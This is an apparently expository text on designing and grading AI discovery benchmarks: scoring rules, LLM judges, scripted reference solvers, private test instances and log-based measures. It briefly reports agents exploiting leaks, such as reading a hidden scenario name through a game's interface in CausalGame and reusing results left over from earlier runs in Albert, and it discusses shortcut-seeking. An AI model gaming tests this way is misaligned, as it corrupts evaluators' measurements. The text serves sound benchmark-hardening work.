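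Edit distance has a different weakness because it can score an empty answer better than a real attempt. The systems in this benchmark have 6.8 true edges on average, so an agent that submitted no edges would have an average edit distance of 6.8, which is lower, and so better, than Sonnet's 7.25 and GPT-5.4's 9.27. It therefore helps to report precision and recall separately, and to show what an empty graph and a random graph would score.

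Deb and colleagues also let agents submit an edge without a direction, which helps when observations alone fit A→B and B→A equally well. An undirected edge still counts as an error in the edit distance, but it earns credit in a separate score for which variables are connected.

### Formulas and machines

A program that compared formulas as text would mark 2(x + 1) wrong if the answer key had 2x + 2. The usual remedy is to evaluate both formulas at many points and compare the results. The points have to cover a wide enough range, since the two feeding formulas in the previous section give nearly identical results up to a food supply of 2 and very different results at 20. Comparing results would also have avoided the fault in the DiscoverPhysics rubrics, where agents lost marks for reporting a power law instead of the equivalent fractional operator.

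For some machines, a program can determine with certainty whether an agent's description is correct. A Mealy machine has a finite number of internal states, and each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. *Automata Learning* (2025) treats two machines as equivalent if the same inputs always give the same outputs. Take a lamp with one button, which needs only two states, on and off. An agent might describe it with four states that count presses in a cycle of four, with the lamp on after the first and third. The grader compares the two machines by running them side by side and trying every input from every pair of states they reach. There are at most 2 × 4 = 8 pairs, so the search always ends. If the outputs match in every pair, the machines agree on all sequences of presses, however long. Any mismatch gives the grader a specific sequence of presses for which the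 agent's description predicts the wrong output.

A benchmark designer can have a perfect test of this kind because they know the system's internal states, which researchers who study real devices usually don't. The designer still has to decide what counts as an output, including whether timing does. *Automata Learning* is mainly about machines that respond after different delays. For these machines, a grader that ignores timing would give full marks to an agent that got only the delays wrong.

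The agent may not need to write the machine down. One task in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has the agent probe an unfamiliar machine and then predict its outputs in an unseen ten-step exam. Predictions are simpler to mark but test the agent less thoroughly, because an agent that misunderstands part of the machine can still pass if the ten steps never reach that part.

### Programs and numbers

Many benchmarks require a working program and run it on private inputs. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), the agent has to rebuild a digital circuit after experimenting on its pins. In the harder setting, most pin names reveal only whether the pin is an input or an output. Hidden tests check the rebuilt circuit's outputs, and the agent can earn credit for efficiency only after passing all of them. The tests are fair because the agent could have tried any of the test inputs on the original circuit, though it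 doesn't know which ones will be tested.

Agents must not have access to the private material. ChiProgramBench runs the original circuit in a separate container without network access. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) discovered a leak in *CausalGame*, a drone-design game, only because some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed. These agents had read the name of the hidden scenario through the game's programming interface. On the affected trials, access to the name raised the drones' survival rate by 18.5 percentage points on average. The researchers then closed the leak and collected their main results again.

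Numerical answers need a tolerance, and its effect depends on which number the designer asks for. In DISCOVERYWORLD's reactor task, the true rule is

frequency = 96 × reading + 102

A program could test whether an agent knows this rule by checking its numerical answers. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the agent believes the frequency is 100 × reading + 60.

| Question | True answer | Agent's answer | Error |
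|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency at a reading of 10 | 1,062 | 1,060 | 0.2% |
| Frequency at a reading of 1 | 198 | 160 | 19% |
| Multiplier | 96 | 100 | 4% |
| Constant | 102 | 60 | 41% |

The agent passes two of these questions and fails the other two. None of the four is best in general, but a designer who cares about the whole rule should ask for the constant or for a prediction at a low reading. An agent that knows the tolerance in advance can also judge when further measurements are no longer worthwhile. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of computer-generated discovery tasks, publishes every scoring rule and checks its hidden truths exactly. When answers are ranges, the interval score serves the same purpose as a tolerance.

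Answers in the wrong format should be counted separately from wrong answers, since a formatting error may be weak evidence of what the agent knows. In *Openhagen Worlds*, one model's failed runs mostly ended in wrong answers rather than malformed ones, even though a limit on its output lowered its score.

### Quiz questions from the world's own records

In a simulated world, a program can write the questions and mark the answers. Liu and colleagues do this in Task2Quiz, starting from the list of facts that defines each text-adventure world. The fact in(apple, kitchen) becomes "Where is the apple?" and "Is the apple in the kitchen?" Other facts yield questions about which rooms connect, which direction one room lies from another, which key fits a lock and whether a box is locked. The 30 worlds produce 1,967 questions.

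As mentioned earlier, the correct answer becomes "can't know" if the agent had no chance to learn the real one.

GPT-5.1 completed 69% of its tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, completed 34% of its tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows about its world. They may well be right, but this comparison could overstate how much the weaker agent knows. An agent that completes fewer tasks probably sees less of the world, so "can't know" is the correct answer to more of its questions, and it can get those right while knowing very little. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately would show how large this effect is.

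The method needs a complete list of facts, which a simple text game has and most real systems don't.

### How well language models detect errors

A language model can read an answer in any format, so a designer who uses one can skip most of this work. But the model may give an answer credit merely because it sounds right.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests this with records of strong agents that search the web and write reports. The researchers had a language model insert one error into a single step or passage of a record, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise checked that the edited version contained the intended error and that the original didn't. This gave 472 pairs. Each of 14 judge models then scored the two versions in each pair separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

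| Where the error was | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These rates are close to 50%, but a tie counts as a failure, so they shouldn't be compared with a coin toss. A judge that always gives both versions eight out of ten fails every time without ever scoring the flawed one higher. The test measures how often a judge detects one small error in a long record, so a judge that fails it might still be able to tell a good investigation from a terrible one.

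Judges did better when they looked at individual steps. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. The best current models weren't among the judges and would probably do better. Even so, these results are a good reason to test a judge on known errors before relying on it.

A judge can also fail because it doesn't have the evidence. In the GroundEval case from the first section, Flynt asked whether someone at a simulated company had created a certain page. The agent wrongly answered that nobody had, without opening the page. The two judges, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the response 0.90 and 0.85, while Flynt's program gave the answer 0. The judges saw neither the agent's log nor the correct answer, so they had no way to catch the error. The REFLECT judges did have the record and still missed about half of the errors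 at best.

Flynt's alternative is a checklist that a program can apply. For each question, the checklist specifies the correct answer, the places the agent should search and the documents the agent may not use. A person reviews the checklist before anyone uses it. The program scores the answer and the search separately, then combines the two scores. For questions about whether something is absent, the answer counts for 30% and the search for 70%. The agent in the example got 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its search, so its total was 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.19. If a share v of the agent's activity broke the access rules, the program multiplies the total by (1 − v)², so an agent that broke the rules in half of its activity keeps a quarter of its score.

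A program always gives the same log the same score, which makes it easy to compare versions of an agent. But a repeatable score can still come from bad questions. On the 39 questions about absence, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average answer score was 0.359 when it could search the company's records and 0.487 when it couldn't see them. Either searching misled the agent or the wording made some answers easy to guess, and replacing the language model judge with a program fixes neither problem.

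### What a free explanation can add

Closed questions can give away what the agent is supposed to discover. One DiscoverPhysics world contains invisible particles. A program could easily mark the question "How many invisible particles are there, and where?", but the question tells the agent that they exist, which is most of the discovery. *EurekaBench* included the grading questions in the task instructions for two of its problems, and the part of Claude Fable 5.1's score that came from scientific insights rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other.

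Withholding the questions until the experiments are over helps because the agent can no longer investigate the hints they contain, though it can still guess. Asking for a free-form explanation gives no hints. The open research problems in *Into the Unknown* (2026) have no complete answer key for a program to use, so GPT-6 Astra grades each submission four times against a rubric.

DiscoverPhysics uses both methods: a program marks the agent's predictions, and Claude Opus 4.6 grades its explanation. Wiemann and colleagues gave 11 models five attempts at each of 22 worlds. These are the results for the best two, both since overtaken:

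| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Explanation score, out of 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Worlds passed in one attempt | 21.7% | 26.4% |

The model with the lowest prediction error didn't have the best explanations, but a gap of 0.02 is within the margin of error. The models' responses to more rounds of experiments are better evidence. After the fourth round, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving while its explanations didn't. Opus's explanations kept improving up to the limit of 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early, then refined the numbers in it without reconsidering the idea behind it.

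The judge comes from the same company as Opus, so it may be biased towards Opus's style. Simple favouritism is unlikely, because the judge scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher at 2, 4 and 8 rounds, but Wiemann and colleagues accept that several judges would be better. A model passes if its error is below 0.1 and its explanation score is at least 0.9, thresholds they call "somewhat arbitrary".

EurekaBench relies much more on language-model judges. It has 26 research problems in six fields, and experts wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about whether a good mechanism would support a particular insight. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol answer these questions for each submission.

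| | Predictive accuracy | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The two agents predicted equally well, so the predictive score didn't reflect the difference in their insights. The comparison with people is less clear, because the questions draw partly on insights that human scientists had already published, and an agent gets no credit for a valuable insight that isn't on the list.

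The judges can also run new experiments in the simulator to work out what follows from an agent's mechanism. They credited Fable with 42.4% of the insights when they had the simulator and 22.7% when they didn't. There is a case for the higher figure, because a theory is more valuable if other people can derive new results from it. But that figure partly reflects the judges' own work, so it is a poor measure of what the agent had worked out. The researchers add that judges may accept confident claims too easily, and experts who reviewed some submissions found certain verdicts too generous.

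CausalGame offers some evidence that judged explanations measure something real. The agent chooses how much armour to put on each of a drone's seven parts, and sees damage only on the drones that survive. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone, so most survivors have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna in response makes survival less likely. After testing up to 200 drones, the agent submits a final design, and the simulator sends out 1,000 copies. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 52.0% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible ones.

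Three language models graded the agents' reports and gave no credit for causal reasoning in roughly nine out of ten sessions. In the antenna scenarios, the average mark for identifying the mechanism rose from 0.05 in the least successful sessions to 0.42 in the most successful, so survival and understanding were related there, although Chen and colleagues describe them as decoupled.

The marks for causal reasoning also helped to predict which designs would hold up. Among sessions with 75% to 85% survival in testing, the final design did 3.0 points better than in testing if the judges had given credit for causal reasoning, and 4.5 points worse if they hadn't. Marks for citing data or reflecting on mistakes did not predict this change. The group that received credit for causal reasoning must be small, since so few reports earned it. The judges also agreed with each other less about causal reasoning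 than about anything else they graded, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the large number of zeros.

Some of this grading doesn't need a language model. Chen and colleagues checked the submitted designs and found that in about 10% of the antenna sessions, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a much stronger one. A test designer could also ask the agent to predict how changing only the antenna's armour would affect survival, and a program could mark the answer.

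### Testing whether another model can use the explanation

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines free-text explanations with grading by program. An agent, the "scientist", runs ten experiments on a simulated system, such as the growth of dugongs (large sea mammals) or people's choices between money now and money later. It then writes an explanation within a length limit. A second model, the "novice", reads the explanation without seeing any of the data and predicts new results. A program grades the predictions, so no model has to judge the explanation's quality.

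The novice is always GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was also the scientist, the novice's predictions were less accurate than the scientist's own, so some of the scientist's knowledge did not reach the novice. Explanations helped more with animal growth than with moral judgments.

The score depends on the novice as well as the explanation. A novice that is bad at arithmetic may misapply a correct formula, and one with prior knowledge of dugongs may make good predictions from a bad explanation. Using the same novice for every scientist makes the comparison fairer, but it still favours explanations that suit GPT-4o, which is now a very old model. A rough explanation that GPT-4o can follow will score better than a precise one that is too hard for it.

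Testing the novice with no explanation, and again with the true rules, would show how much the novice contributes. Suppose its average error is 0.9 with no explanation, 0.5 with the agent's explanation and 0.3 with the true rules. The agent's explanation then reduces the error by 0.4, about two thirds of the 0.6 that is the most any explanation could be expected to achieve.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) builds the second of these tests into its design. Each of its 56 small worlds comes with a note of at most 300 characters that states the rules, and an agent that knows the rules must be able to succeed. The designers also split the rules into 323 facts, each with a multiple-choice question. Every question includes the option "the note does not say", so the grader can tell whether an agent's note left a fact out or got it wrong.

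### Correct answers that a program rejects

An agent's answer can be right at a different level of detail from the answer key. In the earlier system where X1 acts on Y through X2, suppose the agent submits only the edge X1→Y. This is false as a direct effect, so the answer's precision is 0. But raising X1 by one unit raises Y by 6, which is what matters for many practical purposes. *CAMO* also scores ancestors, meaning variables that affect another variable directly or through intermediate steps, and X1→Y would count as correct on that score. A human reader would probably recognize the indirect effect without a second score, and a good language model might too.

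Grading by program can also easily miss partial knowledge. If the LUCA agent had narrowed the fault down to G012 or G018, it would have known much more than an agent with no idea, but a format that accepts only one gene would have forced it to guess. The designer can fix this by letting the agent give each gene a probability, but in general has to foresee the kinds of partial answer that agents will want to give.

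No answer format has room for every possible finding. An agent might discover that an unnamed hidden variable drives both A and B when the form allows only edges between named variables, or it might find a bug in the simulator. Language-model judges don't necessarily solve this problem, because they usually mark against a fixed rubric, as in EurekaBench. A simple precaution is to give agents an optional space for unscored remarks and have a person read them before the next version of the benchmark.

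## Checking the benchmark with scripted agents before testing models

A benchmark's scores can be meaningless even if a program marks every answer consistently. The permitted experiments may not reveal enough to work out the answer, or the answer may be so easy to guess that an agent can do well without understanding the system. Before testing any language model, designers can check for both faults by writing simple agents as ordinary programs and running them on the benchmark.

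Checking for only one of the faults can be misleading. In *Governed Deduction* (2026), a trained model had to decide which premises a policy allows in an argument. It scored 99.19%, but a control showed that a shortcut was enough to get that score. When the researchers removed the shortcut, the model scored 50%. A scripted solver could still derive the right answers from the policy, so the task was still possible and the model hadn't learned to do it.

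### The procedure

An easy level of *Openhagen Worlds* shows how the check works. Exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated. The agent can pool any of the samples and test them together, and the test is positive if the contaminated sample is among them. After at most five tests, the agent must name the sample. A designer would check this level as follows:

1. Write a reference solver. Here it tests half of the remaining candidates each time, which narrows 32 samples to 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so it always succeeds.
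2. Write a naive policy, meaning the strongest plausible agent that doesn't reason its way to the answer. It might test one sample at a time in a fixed order. It finds the contaminated sample in 5 cases out of 32 and otherwise guesses among the other 27, which adds one more case on average. Its success rate is 6/32, or 0.19.
3. Write a shortcut policy for each known trick. One trick is to submit the correct answer from a different instance of the task, which works 1 time in 32, or 0.03.
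4. Run all of these agents on development instances, which are examples used only for designing the benchmark.
5. Admit the level if the reference solver succeeds often enough and the other agents fail often enough. Otherwise, change the level and run them again. With ten tests instead of five, the one-at-a-time policy would succeed in 11 cases out of 32 (0.34), so the designer might cut the number of tests.
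6. Test language models on new instances, and keep those instances private.

The success rates of Openhagen Worlds' scripted agents on this level nearly match this arithmetic: 1.00 for the reference solver, 0.19 for the naive policy and 0.02 for the best shortcut.

Wen and Liu derived the pass marks of Autonomous Science Bench from simulated strategies. Weston and colleagues required their scripted agents to rank in the intended order on every family of tasks. These agents ranged from one that knew the true answers to one that trusted every fit.

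### The levels of Openhagen Worlds

In *Openhagen Worlds*, Alexander Boesgaard Lorup applied this procedure to 178 levels in 27 families. Each family is a program that generates hidden systems of one kind. Fifteen families are "discovery worlds", which include classic puzzles, such as finding a counterfeit coin, and simplified laboratory problems, such as finding a fault in a circuit. Ten families simulate physics or chemistry, and two test long exact computation and auditing evidence. The core tier has 92 levels, and the harder frontier tier has 86.

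On every turn, the agent sees the complete scoring rule, including all tolerances and anything that would end the episode early. In the contamination task, for example, the rule states that running a sixth test gives a score of zero. The scripted agents receive only this same text, so a high score for the reference solver shows that the text contains enough information to solve the level. Lorup's software also discards instances that are not identifiable.

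Each scripted agent plays 64 development instances of a level, and the level must meet all three thresholds:

| Scripted agent | Required success rate | Core levels | Frontier levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solver | at least 0.75 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Naive policy | at most 0.25 | at most 0.19 | at most 0.14 |
| Each shortcut policy | at most 0.35 | at most 0.33 | at most 0.31 |

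The reference solver doesn't need a perfect score, because noisy readings can mislead even an ideal investigator.

One family has the agent find the direct causes of a variable called growth. In a published example, humidity raises pressure and pressure raises growth, while an unobserved factor drives both humidity and growth. An agent that only fitted a regression to the 200 observational records would wrongly name humidity as a direct cause. The reference solver instead ran three interventions:

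| Intervention | Average growth | Average pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.88 | 12.39 |
| Humidity raised from about 8.4 to 13.3 | 28.57 | 17.90 |
| Pressure raised to 18.2 | 29.41 | 18.20 |
| Turbidity raised from about 21.9 to 27.8 | 21.29 | 12.05 |

Turbidity has little or no effect on growth. Setting pressure 5.81 higher raised growth by 7.53, or about 1.30 per unit. Raising humidity increased pressure by 5.51, which should raise growth by about 7.1 even if humidity has no direct effect. Growth rose by 6.7. The task description says that every direct effect on growth is at least 0.6 per unit in size, so a direct effect of humidity would have shifted growth by at least another 2.9 in either direction. The reference solver correctly identified pressure as the only direct cause of growth. The naive policy never succeeded on this family's three core levels.

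### Levels near the threshold

Sixty-four instances are not many. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n instances is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.25 and n = 64, the standard error is about 0.054. If a naive policy scores exactly 0.25, the level just passes, but the policy's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.37. A policy with a true rate of 0.30, which should exclude the level, would still score 0.25 or less about 23% of the time.

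Requiring a pass on two separate sets of 64 instances cuts that 23% to about 5%. Lorup did this for the frontier tier and for the physics and chemistry families. Most levels also pass by a wide margin. But on a further set of instances, the naive policy for one level about rigid-body motion succeeded 17 times out of 64, one more than the threshold allows. On the first set, it had succeeded at most 11 times on any level of that family.

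The contamination puzzles show a larger change. The naive policy for these puzzles solved 10% of the development instances over three levels but 25% of the 72 final instances, which are private and used to compare models. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in a given family, but this is the largest gap among 15 families, so chance is harder to rule out.

Designers should therefore run the scripted agents on the final instances too, and publish their scores next to those of the models. On the core levels of the discovery worlds, the average results on the final instances were:

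| Investigator | Solved |
|---|---|
| Reference solver | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36% |
| Concise-9B | 10% |
| Naive policies | 6% |

The score of Concise-9B, a small model, is weak evidence of any reasoning when compared with the scores of the naive policies, though it would suggest modest ability if the baseline were zero.

The final instances come from a key that Lorup never distributes. A hosted service lets other people test their models on the core tier without seeing how the instances are generated. Lorup also excludes famous puzzles, such as the twelve-coin puzzle, because models may have memorized their solutions.

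Private instances are less useful once the designer has learned from them. *Governed Deduction* recommends fresh instances after any diagnosis of a failed test, because the diagnosis reveals something about the old ones. The frontier tier of Openhagen Worlds doesn't fully meet this standard. Lorup wanted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to solve the hardest levels about 10% to 40% of the time, and used the model's results on the final instances to check whether it did. Choosing levels this way probably makes Flash look worse than it should in comparisons with other models. After the first round, Lorup also revised some of the wording and the way the software reads replies, then ran the same instances again.

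### Which skill a level tests

A level that passes the check may still not test whether an agent can choose good experiments. To find out, Lorup used an "exhaustive design", which uses every experiment it is allowed, in an order set in advance, and then applies the reference solver's analysis to the results. This design doesn't affect whether a level is admitted.

| Family | What the agent must find | Solved by the exhaustive design |
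|---|---|---|
| Mechanism discrimination | Which of four mechanisms is at work | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Heat inclusion | An object hidden in a heated plate | 0.47 to 0.58 |
| Knockout network | Pairs of parts whose joint removal is fatal | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Rule induction | A rule about triples of numbers | 0.02 to 0.28 |

In mechanism discrimination, the choice of experiments hardly matters, so almost all the difficulty is in analyzing the results. An agent that does well may still be poor at designing experiments. In rule induction, an agent that runs a fixed list of experiments usually fails even if it analyzes the results perfectly, so a good score is evidence that the agent chose its experiments well.

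The exhaustive design can score low even on tasks that don't require an agent to adapt to its results. In the knockout family, the agent receives a map of the network and can plan all its experiments before running the first. The exhaustive design fails there because it follows a generic list instead of such a plan. Adding a scripted agent that plans from the task description but never changes its plan would help show whether a task requires adapting.

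Scripted agents can also show that a level requires memory. The frontier tier includes campaigns of three, five, and eight or more stages. In each campaign, the agent answers a series of questions about one hidden system, with one budget shared across them. A version of the reference solver that starts over at each stage succeeds at most 27% of the time on any campaign level, while the version that reuses earlier results succeeds at least 78% of the time. In the longest campaigns, old results disappear from view and the agent has to keep notes. Flash solved 96% of the five-stage contamination campaigns but 6% of the eight-stage ones.

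### What a token limit does to the scores

The reference solver is an ordinary program and uses no tokens, so its success says nothing about whether a language model has enough room to think. Lorup tested this with Flash on 84 frontier instances:

| Investigator | Solved, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Flash, default effort, up to 16,384 tokens per call | 32 |
| Flash, maximum effort, up to 393,216 tokens per call | 57 |
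| GPT-6.1 Sol, no limit set by Lorup | 71 |
| Reference solver | 79 |

More than half of the gap between Flash and the reference solver disappeared. Lorup raised the token limit and the effort setting at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. The original limit was clearly a constraint, since Flash reached it on 27% of its decisions in the frontier tier. At maximum effort, Flash's longest call used about 170,000 tokens, well below the new limit.

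The way cut-off answers are counted can also change a score a great deal. On the core levels of the discovery worlds, Flash solved 58% of its episodes. Another 37% ended without a valid action, almost always because Flash hit the limit twice in a row. Of the episodes it finished, it solved 93%. The 58% figure understates what Flash can work out, and the 93% figure probably overstates it, because harder problems tend to take more thinking and are more likely to hit the limit.

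A strict limit is reasonable for measuring what a model can do at a given price. To find out whether a model can do the reasoning at all, researchers should first try a generous limit on a few instances, and they should always report how many calls were cut off. A small trial like this is cheap, since Flash's average cost per episode at maximum effort ranged from about $0.12 on the easiest frontier levels to $0.53 on the longest campaigns.

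### Information leaks

Scripted agents use only the information that the designer meant to provide, so they can't reveal a leak. A capable language model may look beyond that information, as some did in CausalGame when they read the name of the hidden scenario. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, had a similar problem with its Albert benchmark.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five invented rules. An agent has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules. In early runs, some agents looked for information left over from previous attempts instead of relying on their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since earlier results are useful evidence. But it meant the runs were no longer independent, because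 one model could benefit from another's discoveries. They now isolate each run and restrict what the agent can remember.

*Apodex Discovery* (2026) makes isolation a general design rule. The ground truth must have no way of reaching the agent, and the agent must not be able to retrieve answers from outside. It is also worth checking the task files for clues, as Weston and colleagues did.

The two best models in Albert's published results had different strengths, though both have since been overtaken. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world about cause and effect, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

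These scores somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because Rowstron and Chadha count only the best of three runs in each world. An agent with an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 rules per run, but its best of three runs would average about 3.4. The language-model graders also don't deduct points for false rules, so an agent can add guesses without lowering its score.

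Albert has some rules that no model found. Rowstron and Chadha report no reference solver for these worlds, so it is difficult to tell whether those rules are merely hard to find or can't be found with the instruments.

Rowstron and Chadha built a reference optimizer for a second benchmark, Alloy, in which an agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. Each reading is noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 loses the agent points. They wrote the optimizer with the help of a coding tool, already knowing what the problem was. They then ran each combination of model and setup 50 times. In some setups the agent could write code, pass general advice to later runs, or both, and a filter removed exact ingredient values from the advice. These extra tools helped little overall. When the models could write code, Gemini 3.1 found better materials on average than GPT-5.4 but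 used about 159 experiments, compared with 35. Alloy gives only an outcome score, so it doesn't show whether either model understood how the ingredients interact.

### Faults that nobody scripted

An instance is solvable if a reference solver that sees only the public information solves it even once. But the failure of ten shortcut policies proves only that those ten don't work, and Lorup acknowledges that the check can't rule out shortcuts nobody has written.

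The check can also miss a habit that a model does have. In some frontier campaigns, the agent has to tune linked inner and outer controllers. A scripted agent that tunes the outer controller as if the inner one were perfect succeeds on 44% to 72% of development instances, because a fast inner controller is often close enough to perfect. Lorup reports this habit but doesn't apply the 0.35 threshold to it. A model that scored 60% on these levels might simply have the same habit, though Flash scored 33% or less.

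A program can search a benchmark for unknown shortcuts. *PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about Petri nets, which are diagrams of how a system moves between states. Its designers tried to predict the answers from simple counts, such as the size of the net. The predictions were at most about five percentage points better than a trivial baseline. This method can find a shortcut only if the chosen counts capture it.

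Another way is to give a language model everything except the experiments. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a world of five connected areas, where the agent must predict three readings at the end, after an intervention it hasn't seen. A model that had only the information available before the first observation never got all three right. The 120 instances the researchers checked had 106 different answers, so an agent that always submitted the same answer would be right on at most 15 of them.

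In the same benchmark, the reference solver shows that the necessary evidence can be collected, but does not show whether an investigator could discover the hidden law from it. Li and colleagues already knew the law when they scripted the solver's route, which needs only 39 of the 200 permitted actions to collect the readings from which the answer can be calculated. None of the 13 systems tested predicted all three readings within 200 actions, and a model given the route's complete record also failed. Claude Fable 5.1 later succeeded once, with 600 actions, a qualitative description of the law and some of the evidence already assembled.

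A reference solver can also share a mistake with the grader. If both use the same faulty simulation, the solver will get full marks for wrong answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors of this kind in benchmarks about following written policies. Checking the simulation against independent code is a good safeguard. Lorup compared the heated-plate simulation with one using a different numerical method, and the two agreed to within 0.019 degrees.

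Language models can help find such inconsistencies. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool in which a model compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and environment, then passes likely faults to human experts with the evidence for each. BenchGuard can't find every fault either, so designers should also read a sample of successful runs. If an agent scores well after experiments that couldn't have revealed the answer, it has probably found a shortcut or a leak.

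## Measuring the investigation from the record of experiments

A designer can spot some shortcuts by reading a sample of successful runs, but a benchmark may produce thousands. A program can analyze all of them because the log records each experiment's settings, the number of samples the agent requested, the results and how much of its budget it used. If the program also has the ground truth, it can work out what each experiment could have revealed, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

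Suppose an agent has 100 credits to find the direct causes of an outcome Y among four candidates, A to D. In the hidden system, A affects B, B and D affect Y, and C does nothing. In each experiment, the agent compares samples with one candidate set low to samples with it set high:

| Step | Candidate changed | Other candidates | Samples per group | Credits | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
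| 1 | A | left free | 10 | 20 | +6.0 |
| 2 | A | left free | 10 | 20 | +5.8 |
| 3 | B | held fixed | 10 | 20 | +3.1 |
| 4 | C | held fixed | 2 | 4 | +2.0 |
| 5 | C | held fixed | 2 | 4 | −1.5 |

The agent then names A and B. It is wrong about A, which has a total effect on Y but no direct one, and it has missed D. If seven samples per group are enough to detect a real effect, a program would compute:

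| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled share | experiments that change one candidate and hold the others fixed ÷ all experiments | 3/5 |
| Candidates tested | candidates changed at least once ÷ all candidates | 3/4 |
| Adequate samples | experiments with enough samples ÷ all experiments | 3/5 |
| Budget used | credits spent ÷ credits available | 68/100 |
| Repeats | experiments with the same settings as an earlier one ÷ all experiments | 2/5 |
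| Conflicts followed up | conflicting results that led to another test of that candidate ÷ all conflicts | 0/1 |

Three experiments held the other candidates fixed and three had enough samples, but only the test of B met both conditions, so no single row describes the investigation well.

### What each count misses

Psychologists have long used a measure similar to the controlled share to study how people explore an unfamiliar system. *Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective* sorts students' logs by whether they varied one input at a time fully, partially or not at all, leaving out redundant trials. *Exploring Multiple Goals Balancing in Complex Problem Solving Based on Log Data* describes an earlier study in which good problem solvers used this strategy well, intervened moderately often and frequently watched the system without intervening. Poor problem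 solvers either hardly intervened or intervened constantly.

A high controlled share doesn't guarantee a good plan. In the contamination puzzle from the previous section, an agent that tests one sample at a time has a perfect controlled share but finds the culprit only about one time in five, while an agent that pools samples always finds it. Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019) showed in *Testing one or multiple* that changing several variables at once is more efficient when few of the candidates matter. The definition can also be too strict, because an agent only needs to fix the variables through which a candidate might act on Y. C affects nothing, so the agent could have let the other variables change while testing C, though it couldn't have known that beforehand.

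The share of candidates tested shows whether the agent left any untested, such as D. But an agent may rule out a candidate from observations alone, and the measure counts a useless test as much as a good one. In LUCA, one model tested 526 of 640 genes and another tested only 16, yet their predictions were almost equally good.

Whether a sample is large enough depends on the noise and on the size of the effect. If Y varies randomly with standard deviation σ, an agent has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, when each group has

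n = 16σ² / δ²

samples. For σ = 1, a difference of 2 requires 4 samples per group, a difference of 1 requires 16 and a difference of 0.5 requires 64. The program knows σ and the smallest real effect, but the agent has to estimate them, so it may reasonably fall short. An agent can also need fewer samples because it chose better settings. In a linear system, moving a candidate twice as far doubles the difference in Y and cuts the required sample to a quarter. A program that looks only at n would penalize this agent for a good idea.

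Budget use means little by itself. In *CausaLab*, successful and failed runs both left about half of their interventions unused. Deb and colleagues compare the number of interventions an agent used with the smallest number that would have been enough:

efficiency = smallest sufficient number ÷ max(number used, smallest sufficient number)

If two interventions are enough, an agent that uses four gets an efficiency score of 0.5. An agent that uses none scores 1, so the formula rewards agents for not intervening. With statistical tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reached 100% efficiency by intervening less, but their F1 scores for directed edges fell from 31.7% to 28.0% and from 22.9% to 18.8%, respectively. The classical algorithm had the lowest efficiency, 89.6%, and the best F1, 42.7%. It is safer to compare efficiency only among runs that found the right answer.

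Repeating a test can be wasteful or necessary. In the example, the second test of C was sensible because two samples per group are far too few. The second test of A only confirmed a number that didn't answer the question.

The last row of the table requires a definition of conflict. A program might flag two results for the same candidate that differ by more than twice the standard error of their difference. It must also check that the two experiments measured the same thing. For example, if the agent had tested A again with B held fixed, Y would hardly have changed, but this result would not conflict with the earlier +6.0.

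If the agent has to record its hypothesis as it works, as CausaLab requires, a program can also check that hypothesis against the data. Successful runs mostly ended with hypotheses that fitted the agent's own data, while failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted it. Adding one explicit check before the final answer raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model looks for evidence against its own guess. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit the rule. A test is compatible if the new numbers fit the model's current guess and incompatible if they don't. The measure is the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests.

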